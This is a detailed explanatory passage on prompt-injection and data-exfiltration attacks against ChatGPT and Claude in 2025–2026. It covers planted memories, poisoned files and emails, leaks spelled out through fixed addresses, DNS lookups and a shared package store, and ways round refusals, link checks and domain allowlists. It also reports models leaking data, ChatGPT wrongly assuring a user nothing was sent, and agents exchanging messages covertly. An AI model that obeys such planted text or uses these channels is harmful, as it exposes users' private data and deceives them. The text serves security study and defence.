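The attack chain that Zenity Labs documents begins when a person uploads a file and asks for a summary. Hackread's *AgentFlayer 0-click exploit abuses ChatGPT Connectors to Steal 3rd-party app data* also describes an upload. However, the talk's title included the phrase "0click exploit methods", and its abstract, Black Hat USA's *AI Enterprise Compromise* (2025), described attacks with no phishing, no social engineering and "no human-in-the-loop". Zenity Labs justifies the "0click" label by pointing out that the user doesn't have to click on anything after the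 upload.

In other accounts, the attacker shares the document with the victim through Google Drive, which requires only an email address. According to SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation*, the payload runs when the victim tells ChatGPT to process the file. The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* reports that an unrelated request, such as one for a summary of a recent meeting, could also trigger it. TechSpot calls the attack a "true" zero-click threat, but says the keys are stolen the next time the victim uses ChatGPT.

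Zenity supports the sharing version in outline. Its summary page, *AgentFlayer*, describes hijacking ChatGPT with just an email address, and its press release mentions an "email-triggered" injection. Neither explains how the shared document gets into the context. The most likely route is the connector's search. The user would ask about a meeting, the search would return the planted document among the results, and the model would read the payload. This requires the connector to search files that other people have shared with the user, and the planted document to match the request. Both are plausible, but the step-by-step post shows only the upload, so the published evidence for the sharing version is weaker.

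The disagreement is partly about what "zero-click" means. *Pwn the Enterprise* defines an attack as one-click if the user has to do one ill-advised thing, such as clicking a link, and zero-click if the user can do nothing tangible to protect themselves. By that definition, an attack that needs an upload is zero-click only if uploading a stranger's file is not ill-advised, and a cautious user could at least disconnect Drive first. Security researchers have traditionally used "zero-click" for attacks such as a message that takes over a phone without its owner opening it. Neither version of AgentFlayer meets that standard against ChatGPT, because the victim has to ask ChatGPT for something.

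Being careful with strangers' files helps protect users if the attack needs an upload, but not if sharing a document is enough. In that case, anyone who knows a user's email address can put a document where ChatGPT will search, and the user may never notice it. "Zero-click" describes the sharing version reasonably well, but "no click after the upload" would be more accurate for the upload version.

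Later accounts left out such details. The OECD's *ChatGPT Connectors Vulnerability Enables Zero-Click Data Theft via Poisoned Documents* (2025), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, describes an attack "requiring no user interaction". The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* more cautiously refers to "little or no user involvement" across Zenity's attacks.

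### What left the Drive and what OpenAI fixed

The stolen data had to fit into a web address. The Decoder reports that the attack could transfer only small amounts of data, not whole documents, and TechSpot also mentions a limit per request. This protects long documents better than API keys, which are often only a few dozen characters long. Zenity's payload allowed for several keys in one address. A thief can use a stolen key without ChatGPT until the owner cancels the key, so a fix to ChatGPT would not help someone whose keys had already leaked.

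Zenity's researchers played both attacker and victim and used a demonstration Drive account, so no real user lost anything. Google told SecurityWeek that attackers rarely use prompt injection outside research. The OECD entry still classifies the case as an incident, partly because someone could have used the method maliciously.

Zenity reported the attack to OpenAI before the talk and received a bounty of $1,111. *Pwn the Enterprise* lists the attack as fixed, but explains only that the "injection we used no longer works". OpenAI could have trained the model to refuse that text, closed the Azure route or done both, and none of the accounts specifies which. The Decoder describes a quick patch for the specific flaw and says that the underlying method remained possible. Rehberger published his own Azure attack in August 2025, after asking OpenAI several times over the previous month whether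 it had fixed the bypass and receiving no update. OpenAI tightened url_safe around that time, which closed the Azure route.

Some of Zenity's demonstrations needed no exit channel. Checking image addresses would not have stopped them, because the harm came from what the assistant told its own user. Planted memories made ChatGPT recommend a malicious library (a package of ready-made code) when the user asked for programming help in one demonstration, and persuade the user to do something foolish in another. *Pwn the Enterprise* claims that the attacker gained control of the current ChatGPT conversation and every later one. Zenity's attack on Gemini used an email to make the assistant give the attacker's bank details when the user asked for a supplier's. Google later told SecurityWeek that it had deployed new defences that fix this type of issue.

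## One file that changed ChatGPT's memory and kept leaking, 2025–2026

Zenity's document stole keys once, in the chat where the user uploaded it. On 26 September 2025, Zvika Babo, a researcher at the security company Radware, reported to OpenAI a file that could make ChatGPT leak data in every later chat as well. Babo called his findings ZombieAgent. The attack combined a planted memory, as in SpAIware, with a connected mailbox, and it worked despite rules OpenAI had added to keep memories, connectors and outside addresses apart. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, and Radware published the details on 8 January 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

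### ShadowLeak and requests from OpenAI's servers

ZombieAgent was partly an answer to OpenAI's fix for an earlier attack that Babo had worked on. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes how he and two colleagues attacked Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends five to 30 minutes reading sources and then writes a report. A user can let it read a Gmail account as well as the web. The attacker sends the user an email with hidden instructions, which the agent reads when the user asks for research on the day's emails. Following the instructions, it finds an employee's name and address in a genuine message about personnel, then opens a URL that contains them.

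The researchers needed several attempts to get the agent to make that request. It refused a plain instruction to send the data, and when given a suspicious address, it searched for it online instead of opening it. ChatGPT displayed parts of the model's reasoning at the time, which helped the researchers see where each attempt failed. When told to retry, the agent opened the address, but sometimes left out the personal data. The attack became reliable once the email told the agent to encode the data first, supposedly for security, in a form that anyone can decode. Radware attributes this to the model doing the encoding itself, so that the software handling the request received only a harmless-looking string.

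SpAIware and Zenity's attack sent data out when the app on the user's device fetched an image, while ShadowLeak used a request from a browsing tool on OpenAI's servers. A company monitoring its own laptops and network traffic would not see that request, and the user sees nothing unusual in the reply. Radware also found no restriction like url_safe on the browsing tool, so the attacker could receive the data on any server instead of renting space on a trusted host, which Zenity had done with Azure.

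Radware considers such leaks harder to stop than leaks from the user's device. That is true for users and their employers, but OpenAI is better placed to stop them because every request passes through its systems. Unlike url_safe, a check on the browsing tool would not depend on each app calling it.

Radware reported ShadowLeak on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers, and acknowledged it on 3 September. Infosecurity Magazine links the fix to a new rule that ChatGPT could open a web address only exactly as it had received it. In 2024, ChatGPT's tool for opening web pages followed a similar rule, which Schwartzman got round by supplying a separate address for each possible answer. Babo used the same idea on a larger scale.

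### Four attacks

All four ZombieAgent attacks use lists of ready-made addresses to get data out. They differ in how the payload reaches ChatGPT and what it leaves behind.

In the email attack, the user asks ChatGPT to do something with Gmail, and ChatGPT reads the attacker's message while going through the inbox. It then sends out private data from the mailbox before the user sees a reply. The user doesn't have to open the attacker's email.

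Babo adapted this attack so it could spread. The payload makes ChatGPT collect email addresses from the inbox and send them to the attacker's server, which emails the same payload to each address. Radware (2026) calls this "worm-like" in the press release. A computer worm usually copies itself from machine to machine without help, but this payload does nothing until a recipient who has connected Gmail to ChatGPT asks ChatGPT about their email. Radware demonstrated the technique but gives no measurement of how far it would spread.

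In the file attack, the victim shares a poisoned file with ChatGPT, which follows the file's instructions and sends out data during that chat. The data can come from a connected account, the chat history or memory. Babo got data out through OpenAI's servers and through images that the user's browser loaded, although Radware found images less reliable and easier to block. Radware calls the file attack "one-click", counting the upload as the click, while Zenity had called its own upload attack "0click".

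The file attack steals whatever ChatGPT can reach during a single chat. The fourth attack also begins with a shared file, but this one changes ChatGPT's memory so that the leaks start in later chats.

### How the planted rules worked

OpenAI had three rules that should have prevented this:

- Once ChatGPT had used a connector in a chat, it could not use memory in the same chat.
- ChatGPT could not open an outside address that came from memory.
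- ChatGPT could not alter an address before opening it.

Together, these bans covered the attacks that researchers had already shown. The ban on using memory after a connector kept a malicious email from planting an instruction there. The ban on addresses from memory would have stopped SpAIware, which planted an instruction containing the address of the attacker's image. The ban on altering addresses kept ChatGPT from adding a secret to one, as it had done in ShadowLeak.

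Babo's persistent attack avoided breaking any of them:

1. The attacker sends the victim an email with a particular subject line. It contains instructions for stealing data and a list of ready-made addresses.
2. The victim shares a poisoned file with ChatGPT. No connector is in use, so ChatGPT can still write to memory, and the payload makes it save two standing instructions. One tells it to find and obey the attacker's email whenever the user sends a message. The other tells it to save any sensitive information the user shares.
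3. The victim opens a new chat and types something. ChatGPT reads its memories, including the planted ones, before it has used a connector.
4. ChatGPT uses the Gmail connector to fetch the attacker's email, as the memory instructs.
5. ChatGPT opens addresses from the email in an order that spells out the stolen data, and then answers the user.

The ban on combining memory and connectors protected memory from anything a connector brought in, but it didn't protect the user's accounts from what was already in memory. Tenable, in separate research, says that ChatGPT's model takes memories into account before each response. A planted memory could therefore always influence the chat before its first connector call.

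OpenAI also treated a shared file differently from an email, although a stranger can write either. If ChatGPT had lost access to memory after reading any outside text, the file could not have planted the two instructions.

The ban on opening addresses from memory failed because the planted instruction contained no web addresses, only directions to an email that did. The addresses ChatGPT opened therefore came from Gmail, not from memory. To catch this, the software would have had to record that a memory had led ChatGPT to read the email, and apply the memory's restrictions to the email too.

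This arrangement also let the attacker keep the stored instruction short and harmless-looking. Presumably the attacker could change the commands by sending another email with the same subject line, as Rehberger had done with his numbered GitHub pages. The victim could stop the attack by deleting either the memory or the email, but if they deleted only the email, ChatGPT would still act on the next one.

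The second planted instruction told ChatGPT to save sensitive information. Radware does not explain how ChatGPT could do this in a chat where it had just used Gmail. It may have written the memory before opening the mailbox. Otherwise, OpenAI's rule would have blocked the save.

The rule did make the attack harder, because an email alone could not write to memory and the attacker needed the victim to share a file. Radware's press release obscures this by saying that ZombieAgent can plant rules in memory and that a "single malicious email" could start a growing campaign with no user interaction. In Babo's technical account, an email starts the one-time theft and the spread, but the lasting change to memory comes from a shared file. SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* also describes theft "without user interaction", but later describes the user sharing the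 file.

The press release also quotes a Radware vice president as saying that attackers are "already exploiting" the blind spot such agents create. It names no attacker or victim, and its legal notice lists that sentence as an example of a forward-looking statement. Radware sells protection for AI agents and used the announcement to promote a webinar.

A ban in both directions would have stopped the chain at the fourth step, because ChatGPT could not have opened Gmail after reading a memory. But ChatGPT may read memories in any chat, so users would have had to choose between using memory and letting ChatGPT search their accounts. OpenAI has since let ChatGPT use connected apps for its memory, so the separation that Babo found no longer seems to exist in that form.

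### Spelling out a secret with fixed addresses

ChatGPT could not alter the addresses the attacker supplied, but it could still choose which ones to open, and those choices could reveal data. Babo's basic list had 37 addresses on the attacker's server, with one for each letter, one for each digit and one for a space. ChatGPT found the secret, put it into lowercase and opened one address for each character. To send the name "Zoe", it would open the addresses for z, o and e, and the attacker could read the name in the server's log.

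Information theory measures how much ChatGPT reveals with each request. A choice between two equally likely options conveys one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Four options convey two bits and eight convey three. A choice among N permitted addresses conveys at most log₂ N bits. Babo's list has 37 addresses, so each request reveals at most about 5.2 bits.

Leaking a secret of B bits therefore takes at least B ÷ log₂ N requests, rounded up to a whole number. The table shows this minimum for four invented secrets.

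| Secret | Bits | Requests with 2 addresses | Requests with 37 | Requests with 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a yes-or-no question | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Date of birth within the past 100 years | 15.2 | 16 | 3 | 2 |
| Seven-digit postal code | 23.3 | 24 | 5 | 3 |
| Random 40-character key of digits, capitals and small letters | 238.2 | 239 | 46 | 24 |

These minimums assume that ChatGPT packs the data perfectly. Babo's method spells one character per request, so the postal code would take seven requests. It would also corrupt the key, because his list does not distinguish uppercase from lowercase letters.

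If ChatGPT can write freely into an address, it can send all 40 characters of the key in a single request. Under an exact-match rule, which permits only addresses identical to ones ChatGPT has received, sending the key takes dozens of requests. The rule slows a leak but doesn't stop it, and it hardly slows the smallest leaks. Whether someone is pregnant or looking for another job is a single bit, which ChatGPT can send with one permitted address by opening it for "yes" and doing nothing for "no".

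A limit on requests per message would help, but less against a planted memory, which can leak data across several messages. In 2024 Schwartzman found that ChatGPT would open at most ten addresses per prompt. If the same limit had applied to Babo's list, one message could have leaked about 52 bits, far too few for the key. But the planted instruction ran every time the user sent a message, so with perfectly efficient encoding, five messages could have leaked the whole key.

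Spelling can also fail because requests may arrive out of order. Software that keeps a copy of each page it opens may not request the same page again, so the second "n" in "Anna" might never reach the attacker. Schwartzman had noticed that ChatGPT would not open the same address twice. Babo solved both problems by numbering the addresses, so that each position in a word had its own set of letters and digits and the attacker could see where each character belonged. A ten-character block then needed 360 addresses, and each request carried no more data than before.

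Longer secrets are also more likely to contain a mistake. If ChatGPT picked the right address for each character 99% of the time, a 40-character secret would arrive intact in only about two out of three attempts. A single wrong character makes a key useless, although a slightly misspelled name would still be useful to a thief.

Radware nevertheless claims a "100% success rate" for the improved version of ZombieAgent it sent on 29 September 2025 to Bugcrowd, the platform that handles OpenAI's bug reports. Radware does not say how many times it ran the attack or how long the stolen data was. Bugcrowd reproduced the attack the next day, which confirms that it worked but not how often.

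The rate may not hold elsewhere. Radware also claimed a 100% success rate for ShadowLeak, but the email it printed closely matches the restructuring email that OpenAI says worked half the time in testing. The two figures may refer to different versions of the email, since Radware says it had several.

### OpenAI's check for public addresses

Radware does not say how OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent in December. On 28 January 2026, OpenAI published an account of the tightened url_safe, which checks whether an address is on a list of those already public on the web. The rule that Babo bypassed let ChatGPT open any address it had received, even one from an attacker's email.

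OpenAI reasons that an address that exists independently of a user's conversation is much less likely to contain that user's private data. A crawler, a program that visits web pages and records their addresses, builds the list without access to anyone's chats or account. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links*, ChatGPT asks the user to confirm every link to a website that has asked OpenAI not to catalogue it.

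OpenAI says the same mechanism now covers searches and page visits in Deep Research, as well as page visits in Atlas, its web browser. That closes the gap that ShadowLeak exploited. It's unclear why the mechanism didn't stop ZombieAgent, since Embrace The Red dates the tightening of url_safe to around August 2025, a month before Babo reported the attack. Either the check didn't yet cover the tool he used, or his addresses passed it.

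The check should block the addresses on Babo's original list unless the crawler had already found his pages. But an attacker who publishes 37 pages and waits for the crawler to record them can again receive 5.2 bits per request, because that figure depends only on how many addresses ChatGPT may open, whether or not they are public. Rehberger had already pointed out this weakness, and he says OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges it.

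He also suggests that an attacker could use thousands of pages as a vocabulary. Each extra bit per request requires doubling the number of pages, so a list of 4,096 pages conveys 12 bits per request, only a little more than twice as much as a list of 37. But if each page stood for a common word, ChatGPT could send a readable sentence in a few requests.

OpenAI's guarantee is narrowly worded and says the check is meant to prevent the agent from quietly leaking user data "through the URL itself". This is reasonable for a single address, but it does not cover what an attacker can learn from the order in which ChatGPT visits several such pages. OpenAI describes the check as one layer of protection alongside training, monitoring and product controls.

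The check still makes theft harder. An attacker can no longer send out a key in one request without a warning, and has to publish the pages in advance, where OpenAI's crawler will see them. Dozens of near-identical pages on one site, each standing for a letter, might be noticeable, though an attacker who used the ordinary articles of an established blog would be harder to spot.

Rehberger also proposes that ChatGPT refuse to visit the same address twice in a session, or reuse a saved copy. If the order of the requests was unreliable, an attacker with 37 addresses could then learn at most 37 bits per session, one for each address ChatGPT did or didn't visit. That is enough for the postal code in the table but not for the key. But Babo's numbered addresses never repeat, so an attacker with a few hundred indexed pages could still send ten characters. A firm limit on leaks would also require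 a limit on how many outside pages ChatGPT may open, and Deep Research is useful largely because it opens many.

Anthropic took a more restrictive approach after a leak in Claude. In July 2026 Willison described how researchers had used web_fetch, Claude's tool for reading web pages, to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic responded by stopping the tool from following links in pages it had fetched. This prevents an attacker's page from offering Claude a set of links to choose from, but it also prevents Claude from following useful ones.

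### A changed medical history

Radware also demonstrated harm that requires no outside address. ChatGPT can add, edit and delete memories, and a shared file can instruct it to do so. Babo manipulated a stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful and misleading medical advice. Radware mentions this only briefly and prints neither the altered history nor the advice, so readers can't judge how dangerous the advice was.

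Advice that is sound for most people can injure someone whose allergy has disappeared from ChatGPT's memory. The user might have no reason to doubt the advice, because it would fit what ChatGPT appears to have stored about them. When Rehberger reported false memories in 2024, OpenAI classed them as a model safety issue rather than a security flaw. That classification is harder to defend when a stranger's file can change the facts on which ChatGPT bases medical advice. Withholding the memory tool once ChatGPT has read a stranger's file, as Rehberger proposed, would prevent this, whereas checking outgoing links would not.

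## Leaks through the code sandboxes of Claude and ChatGPT, 2025–2026

OpenAI's checks on images and links apply to addresses that ChatGPT displays or opens with its browsing tools, but an assistant can also send data with a program it has written. When a user uploads a spreadsheet and asks for a chart, the assistant usually writes a short program and runs it in the code sandbox, where the program can read the file. If the sandbox can reach another computer, the program can send data there without displaying an image or opening a page, so the checks on images and links don't apply.

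A sandbox is more useful with some network access, because programs rely on ready-made software packages that the sandbox may have to download. The company decides what the sandbox may contact, and a payload that makes the model run code can use whatever the company has left open. Between October 2025 and September 2026, researchers described three such openings. Claude's sandbox could reach Anthropic's own file service. ChatGPT's could look up domain names and write to a store of software packages that other accounts also used.

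The attacks on Claude began with an uploaded document, while those on ChatGPT began with a pasted prompt, a shared chat or a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT that someone has set up with their own instructions and files).

### Claude and the attacker's API key

In October 2025 Johann Rehberger, who had found SpAIware, examined a new feature that let code in Claude's sandbox make network requests. Anthropic had named the default setting "Package managers only" and said it let Claude download software from approved services such as npm, PyPI and GitHub. Briefly's *Anthropic's Claude convinced to exfiltrate private data* reports that network access was on by default for Pro and Max accounts. Team accounts had no access until an administrator enabled it for everyone, and Enterprise accounts also started without it. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* notes that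 the attack works only with network access.

The list of approved domains was short, and the first entry was Anthropic's API, the interface through which other programs use Claude. Anyone can open an account and get an API key. The API can store files, and the key sent with a file determines which account receives it. A program in the victim's sandbox could therefore use the attacker's key to upload the victim's file to the attacker's account.

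Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* sets out the chain:

1. The user gives Claude a document from the attacker and asks for a summary.
2. The payload in the document makes Claude fetch the user's most recent past conversation and save it as a file in the sandbox. Claude had only recently gained the ability to search past chats.
3. The payload makes Claude run a short program that uploads the file to Anthropic's file service with the attacker's key.
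4. The attacker opens the file in their own account and can ask Claude questions about it.

Each upload could hold up to 30 megabytes, according to the API documentation that Rehberger cites, and the program could upload several files. Sending 30 megabytes (240 million bits) through Babo's 37 fixed addresses, at about 5.2 bits per request, would take some 46 million requests. This leak could carry whole documents and long chat histories, whereas the earlier ones suited keys, names and short messages.

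Anthropic had approved the destination by its domain, as OpenAI had done with Azure. Anthropic owned the domain, but this gave no protection because every customer's files go to the same address. Rehberger suggested that the sandbox should let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account, which would require the software to check each request's account as well as its domain. He also thought it quite possible that other approved domains allowed similar attacks. GitHub, for instance, stores files for anyone who opens an account.

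Claude's training made the attack harder. Rehberger's payload worked on the first try, but Claude then refused it for some time, apparently because of the API key in the text. Disguising the key with simple encodings did not work reliably, although encoding the stolen data had made ShadowLeak reliable against ChatGPT. Rehberger finally succeeded by surrounding the harmful instructions with a lot of harmless code. He withheld the exact payload and gave no success rate.

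### Anthropic's two answers

Rehberger reported the leak on 25 October 2025 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. An hour later he learned that the report was out of scope because Anthropic considered the problem a model safety issue. OpenAI had used the same category in 2024 for the false memories he reported, but those had not sent any data out, while the Claude attack sent a private conversation to a stranger's account. Rehberger blamed the default network setting and objected to the safety label because, in his view, safety protects users from accidents and security protects them from adversaries.

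On 30 October Anthropic reversed the decision and attributed the closure to a mistake in its process. It confirmed that researchers could report such leaks as vulnerabilities, but this change in classification did not block the channel.

Anthropic's documentation had already warned that someone could trick Claude into sending information from its context to malicious third parties. It advised users to watch Claude while using the feature and to stop it if it accessed data unexpectedly. That advice is hard to follow for someone who has requested a summary and has no reason to check each command. The setting's name, "Package managers only", also suggested that Claude could not send private files to strangers. Users could turn network access off or approve only particular domains, but they first had to realise that the default was unsafe.

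### A Word document in Claude Cowork

Anthropic released Claude Cowork as a research preview in January 2026. Two days later, the security company PromptArmor demonstrated that the same channel worked in Cowork. In a 14 January post, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, Willison (2026) called the attack a creative way around Cowork's list of permitted domains.

Cowork can work on a folder on the user's computer, so the attacker could take files that the user had never uploaded to a chat. In PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, the victim connects a folder of confidential property documents and uploads a Word file found online. The file is disguised as a "skill", which is written instructions that teach Claude how to do a kind of task. It hides the payload in white one-point text with tight line spacing. When the victim asks Cowork to analyse the folder using the skill, the payload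 makes Claude upload the largest file it can find, again with the attacker's API key. In the demonstration, this was a loan estimate with financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers. Cowork never asked for approval.

Using a skill made the attacker's job easier because people upload skills for Claude to follow, not just to read as it would a document it was asked to summarize. A model could reasonably give a skill's instructions more weight, even though the victim had approved only the visible ones. PromptArmor states that an ordinary document would also have worked. Its main demonstration did not test that, but Rehberger's document had already succeeded in the Claude chat app when the user only asked for a summary.

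PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, for the attack on the property files. In a separate test, the more resistant Opus 4.5 leaked customer records after a supposed developer uploaded a malicious guide to connecting a new tool. The tests show that both models could fail, but they don't show how often this would happen.

Anthropic advised Cowork users not to grant access to sensitive local files and to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. PromptArmor pointed out that Anthropic was also encouraging people to let Cowork organise their desktops, where many keep sensitive files. It quoted Willison's objection that it isn't fair to expect people who don't program to recognise suspicious actions. Even many programmers would see nothing unusual in a command that uploads a file to Anthropic, since they would have to notice that the key in it was not their own.

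PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of AI suppliers, published because Anthropic had acknowledged Rehberger's flaw but had not fixed it almost twelve weeks after he reported it. Neither PromptArmor nor Rehberger records a later fix, so it is unclear whether or when Anthropic fixed the flaw.

### A patient's name in a domain lookup

OpenAI had a stricter rule for ChatGPT's sandbox, which it described as unable to make direct outbound network requests. Check Point Research, the research arm of a security company, tried to reach outside computers from the sandbox and failed. But programs in the sandbox could still look up domain names, and Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) explains how those lookups could carry data.

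Computers find each other by numeric addresses, so a program that has only a website's name must first look up its address. It sends the name to a resolver, a server that finds the address by querying other servers. If the resolver doesn't already have the address, its query eventually reaches the server responsible for the website's domain. The domain's owner controls that server and can record every name it receives.

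The owner of the invented domain `pictures.example` from earlier can receive the word "blue" if a program looks up `blue.pictures.example`. The program doesn't have to connect to that computer afterwards, and the computer doesn't have to exist. A firewall that blocks every connection to the outside therefore doesn't stop the leak if the resolver still forwards the lookup. Security specialists call this DNS tunnelling, after the domain name system that handles the lookups, and attackers had used it against company networks long before ChatGPT existed.

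The rules for domain names limit how much data one lookup can carry. A full name can have at most 253 characters and doesn't distinguish capitals from small letters. If the attacker's domain takes up about 20 characters, roughly 230 remain for data. With an alphabet of 32 symbols, each character carries five bits, so one lookup can carry about 1,150 bits, or 140 bytes. A random 40-character key would fit into one lookup, and a 2,000-character summary would need about 15. A 30-megabyte file, which Claude could upload in one request, would need more than 200,000 lookups.

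An attacker using this channel would therefore do better to steal a short summary than the whole document, and Check Point's demonstration did that. The researchers built a custom GPT that acted as a personal doctor, and put the payload in the GPT rather than in a file. The user uploaded a PDF of laboratory results that included the patient's name, described some symptoms and asked for help interpreting the results. The GPT gave its assessment as expected, while the researchers' server received the assessment and the patient's name from the PDF.

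When the user then asked whether the uploaded data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT answered that it had not and that the file was stored only in a secure internal location. According to Check Point Research, the model assumed the sandbox could not send data out, so it did not treat the lookups as a transfer to resist or ask the user about. A model has no record of network traffic to check, so its answer can only reflect what its training and instructions indicate about the sandbox. OpenAI also believed that the sandbox could not send data out.

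When a custom GPT tries to send data to an outside service, ChatGPT is supposed to show the user the destination and the data and ask for approval. The lookups never triggered that request. OpenAI also tells users that people who build custom GPTs can't see individual conversations with those GPTs, but the hidden channel made this untrue.

The lookups could also carry commands into the sandbox. The attacker's server could put pieces of a command in its answers, and a program in the sandbox could assemble the pieces and run the command. The researchers used this to get a remote shell, which let them type commands into the sandbox from elsewhere and read the results. These commands did not pass through the model, so its training to refuse harmful requests could not block them.

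The attack could start with a custom GPT or with a prompt that the victim copied from a website and pasted into an ordinary chat. People often share prompts that supposedly make ChatGPT more productive, and Check Point suggested that attackers could also advertise one as a trick for unlocking paid features. Victims would expect such a trick to contain strange text and might not question a long, unreadable passage. Once they pasted the prompt, every later message in that chat could leak.

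OpenAI told Check Point that it had already identified the underlying problem itself, and finished deploying the fix on 20 February 2026. Check Point published its findings on 30 March. Its head of research, Eli Smadja, told The Hacker News (2026) that people should not "assume AI tools are secure by default". Check Point sells security products and has an interest in that conclusion, but OpenAI's description of the sandbox was wrong.

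### A software store that worked as a mailbox

In June 2026 Check Point found another channel, which did not need the internet. Its report of 8 September describes how one ChatGPT account could pass messages to another through a service inside OpenAI's network.

The sandboxes could not download packages from the internet, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal copy of Artifactory, JFrog's product for storing and distributing software. IlSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account* explains that the credentials in each sandbox also let a program edit an item's properties, which are short labelled notes attached to a stored package or folder. The researchers wrote a test note from one account and read it from another. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that they could split data too long for one note and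 reassemble it in the other account.

OpenAI had separated the sandboxes from the internet and from one another. But the sandboxes could all write to the same store, so two accounts could use it to exchange messages. Read-only credentials would have removed this channel and still let programs download their packages.

Check Point used the mailbox to read a victim's email:

1. The victim opens a shared chat that the attacker has prepared, pastes in the attacker's prompt or uses the attacker's custom GPT. This gives ChatGPT a hidden instruction to look for tasks in a particular note.
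2. The attacker writes a task into that note from a sandbox in their own account.
3. The victim sends an ordinary message. ChatGPT answers it, and also reads the task and uses the connected Gmail account to carry it out.
4. ChatGPT writes the result into another note, where the attacker collects it.

The data travelled from one customer's sandbox to another's without leaving OpenAI's systems, so it never went through a check on outside addresses. As with ShadowLeak, an employer monitoring its own network would not have seen it.

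The victim's chat first had to contain the instruction, so the attacker could not pick any account and read its mail, IlSoftware.it stresses. The hidden task then ran with the permissions the victim had already given ChatGPT, according to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026). Check Point demonstrated the theft with Gmail and named Google Drive, Microsoft Teams and GitHub as other possible targets. The attacker could also get files and messages from the same chat.

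The victim's only clue was a small label reading "Talked to Gmail", which appeared with the reply after ChatGPT had already read the mail, according to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026). A user who spotted it could disconnect Gmail but could not undo the theft. CNews' *Чужую почту в Gmail можно читать с помощью ChatGPT* (2026) recommends setting connected apps to "Always ask" where that option exists, so that ChatGPT needs permission before it opens the mailbox. This would help most when the user had asked about something unrelated to email, because a request for Gmail would then look odd. A user who had just asked for a summary of the inbox would probably approve it.

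OpenAI confirmed that it had taken the internal store out of service, and CNews reports that the channel was already unavailable when Check Point finished its report. Neither the exact date nor the reason is public. Mynavi News presents the shutdown as OpenAI's response to Check Point, but OpenAI may have had another reason. Its experimental agents had used an Artifactory store to exchange messages during internal security tests, in the incident that ended with an intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face.

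According to medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026), Check Point claims that it demonstrated the weakness before the agents acted and that both cases trace back to the same shared service. IlSoftware.it draws a narrower comparison, saying that the agents exploited different vulnerabilities and also got the store to make internet requests for them, while Check Point's attack only passed notes between customers' accounts.

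### Could an uploaded file have done the same?

Both channels in ChatGPT worked the same way whether the instruction came from a pasted prompt or a PDF. Once the model ran the attacker's code, the resolver would pass on a lookup and the software store would accept a note. A poisoned file would first have had to get the model to run that code, and there were several obstacles to that.

An attack through an uploaded file would have worked only if the model obeyed the file. A pasted prompt arrives as the user's own message, and a custom GPT's instructions come from its builder, so the model is supposed to follow both. Text in an uploaded file has less authority, although ChatGPT had obeyed both Zenity's document and Babo's file. The model may have been less likely to refuse the domain lookups than an image address with a key in it, since it did not treat lookups as a way of sending data. But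 being told to run an unexplained program during a summary could also have made it more likely to refuse, and Check Point's demonstrations don't show which effect would have been stronger.

The model would also have had to use the sandbox, which it may not do for a short text document because the text is already in its context. A spreadsheet would be a better carrier, since users expect ChatGPT to analyse one by running code, and a few extra lines would attract less notice.

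The file's instructions could have kept stealing data only while they remained in the context, which could have been for the rest of the chat in which the user uploaded the file. Check Point's pasted prompt also lasted for the rest of its chat. To reach later chats, the file would have had to plant a memory, as Babo's did. With the software store, that memory would only have needed to tell ChatGPT which note to read, much as Babo's memory had pointed to an email.

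Stealing email would have required one more step, because the sandbox had no access to Gmail. The model would have had to call the Gmail connector, receive the messages in its context and copy them into the program that wrote the note. The confirmation step that Rehberger had proposed for untrusted chats would have given the user a chance to stop the theft at that point. It would not have protected the patient's medical file, because the user had already uploaded it to the chat.

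Malicious custom GPTs came closest to a poisoned-file attack. Their builders can attach files as well as instructions, and Check Point Research states that either could contain the malicious logic. But the attacker supplied those files when building the GPT, so this doesn't show that ChatGPT would have followed the same text in a document the victim uploaded. The abstract of a talk at AppSec Day Israel (2026) claims a leak between ChatGPT accounts that started with a spreadsheet, but it describes an attack on the software that opens the file rather than the use of hidden text to manipulate the model.

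## How often planted memories take hold: the 2026 experiments

In 2024 and 2025, researchers showed that they could plant memories in ChatGPT and Gemini, but few counted their attempts. For *Hidden in Memory* (May 2026), Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues gave hundreds of poisoned files to six language models and measured how often a model stored the attacker's memory, recalled it in a later conversation and acted on it.

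They call the attack "sleeper memory poisoning", because the false memory does nothing until a later conversation brings it up.

### Written, retrieved, used

Pulipaka and colleagues write M for the user's stored memories and U for what the user submits, which here is a question and a document. The attacker controls only part of the document, can't see M, and takes no part in later conversations.

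A function W decides what to store. After the conversation, the store contains the old memories plus whatever W has added:

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

Later the user submits something new, U′. A function R picks memories from the store that seem to bear on it, and the language model G writes a reply y from the new input and those memories:

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

The attack succeeds only if W stores the attacker's memory, R returns it for U′, and G then gives a reply or takes an action that serves the attacker. The researchers therefore define success as the product I_inj × I_ret × I_use, where each factor is 1 if its stage worked and 0 if it didn't.

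The 2026 experiments measured a rate for each stage. The writing rate is the share of poisoned documents that made the system store the intended memory, and a stored note with a different meaning doesn't count. The retrieval rate is the share of planted memories that the system brought back in a new conversation. The use rate is the share of conversations in which the memory influenced the model, counting only those where the memory was in the context.

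### 700 documents and six models

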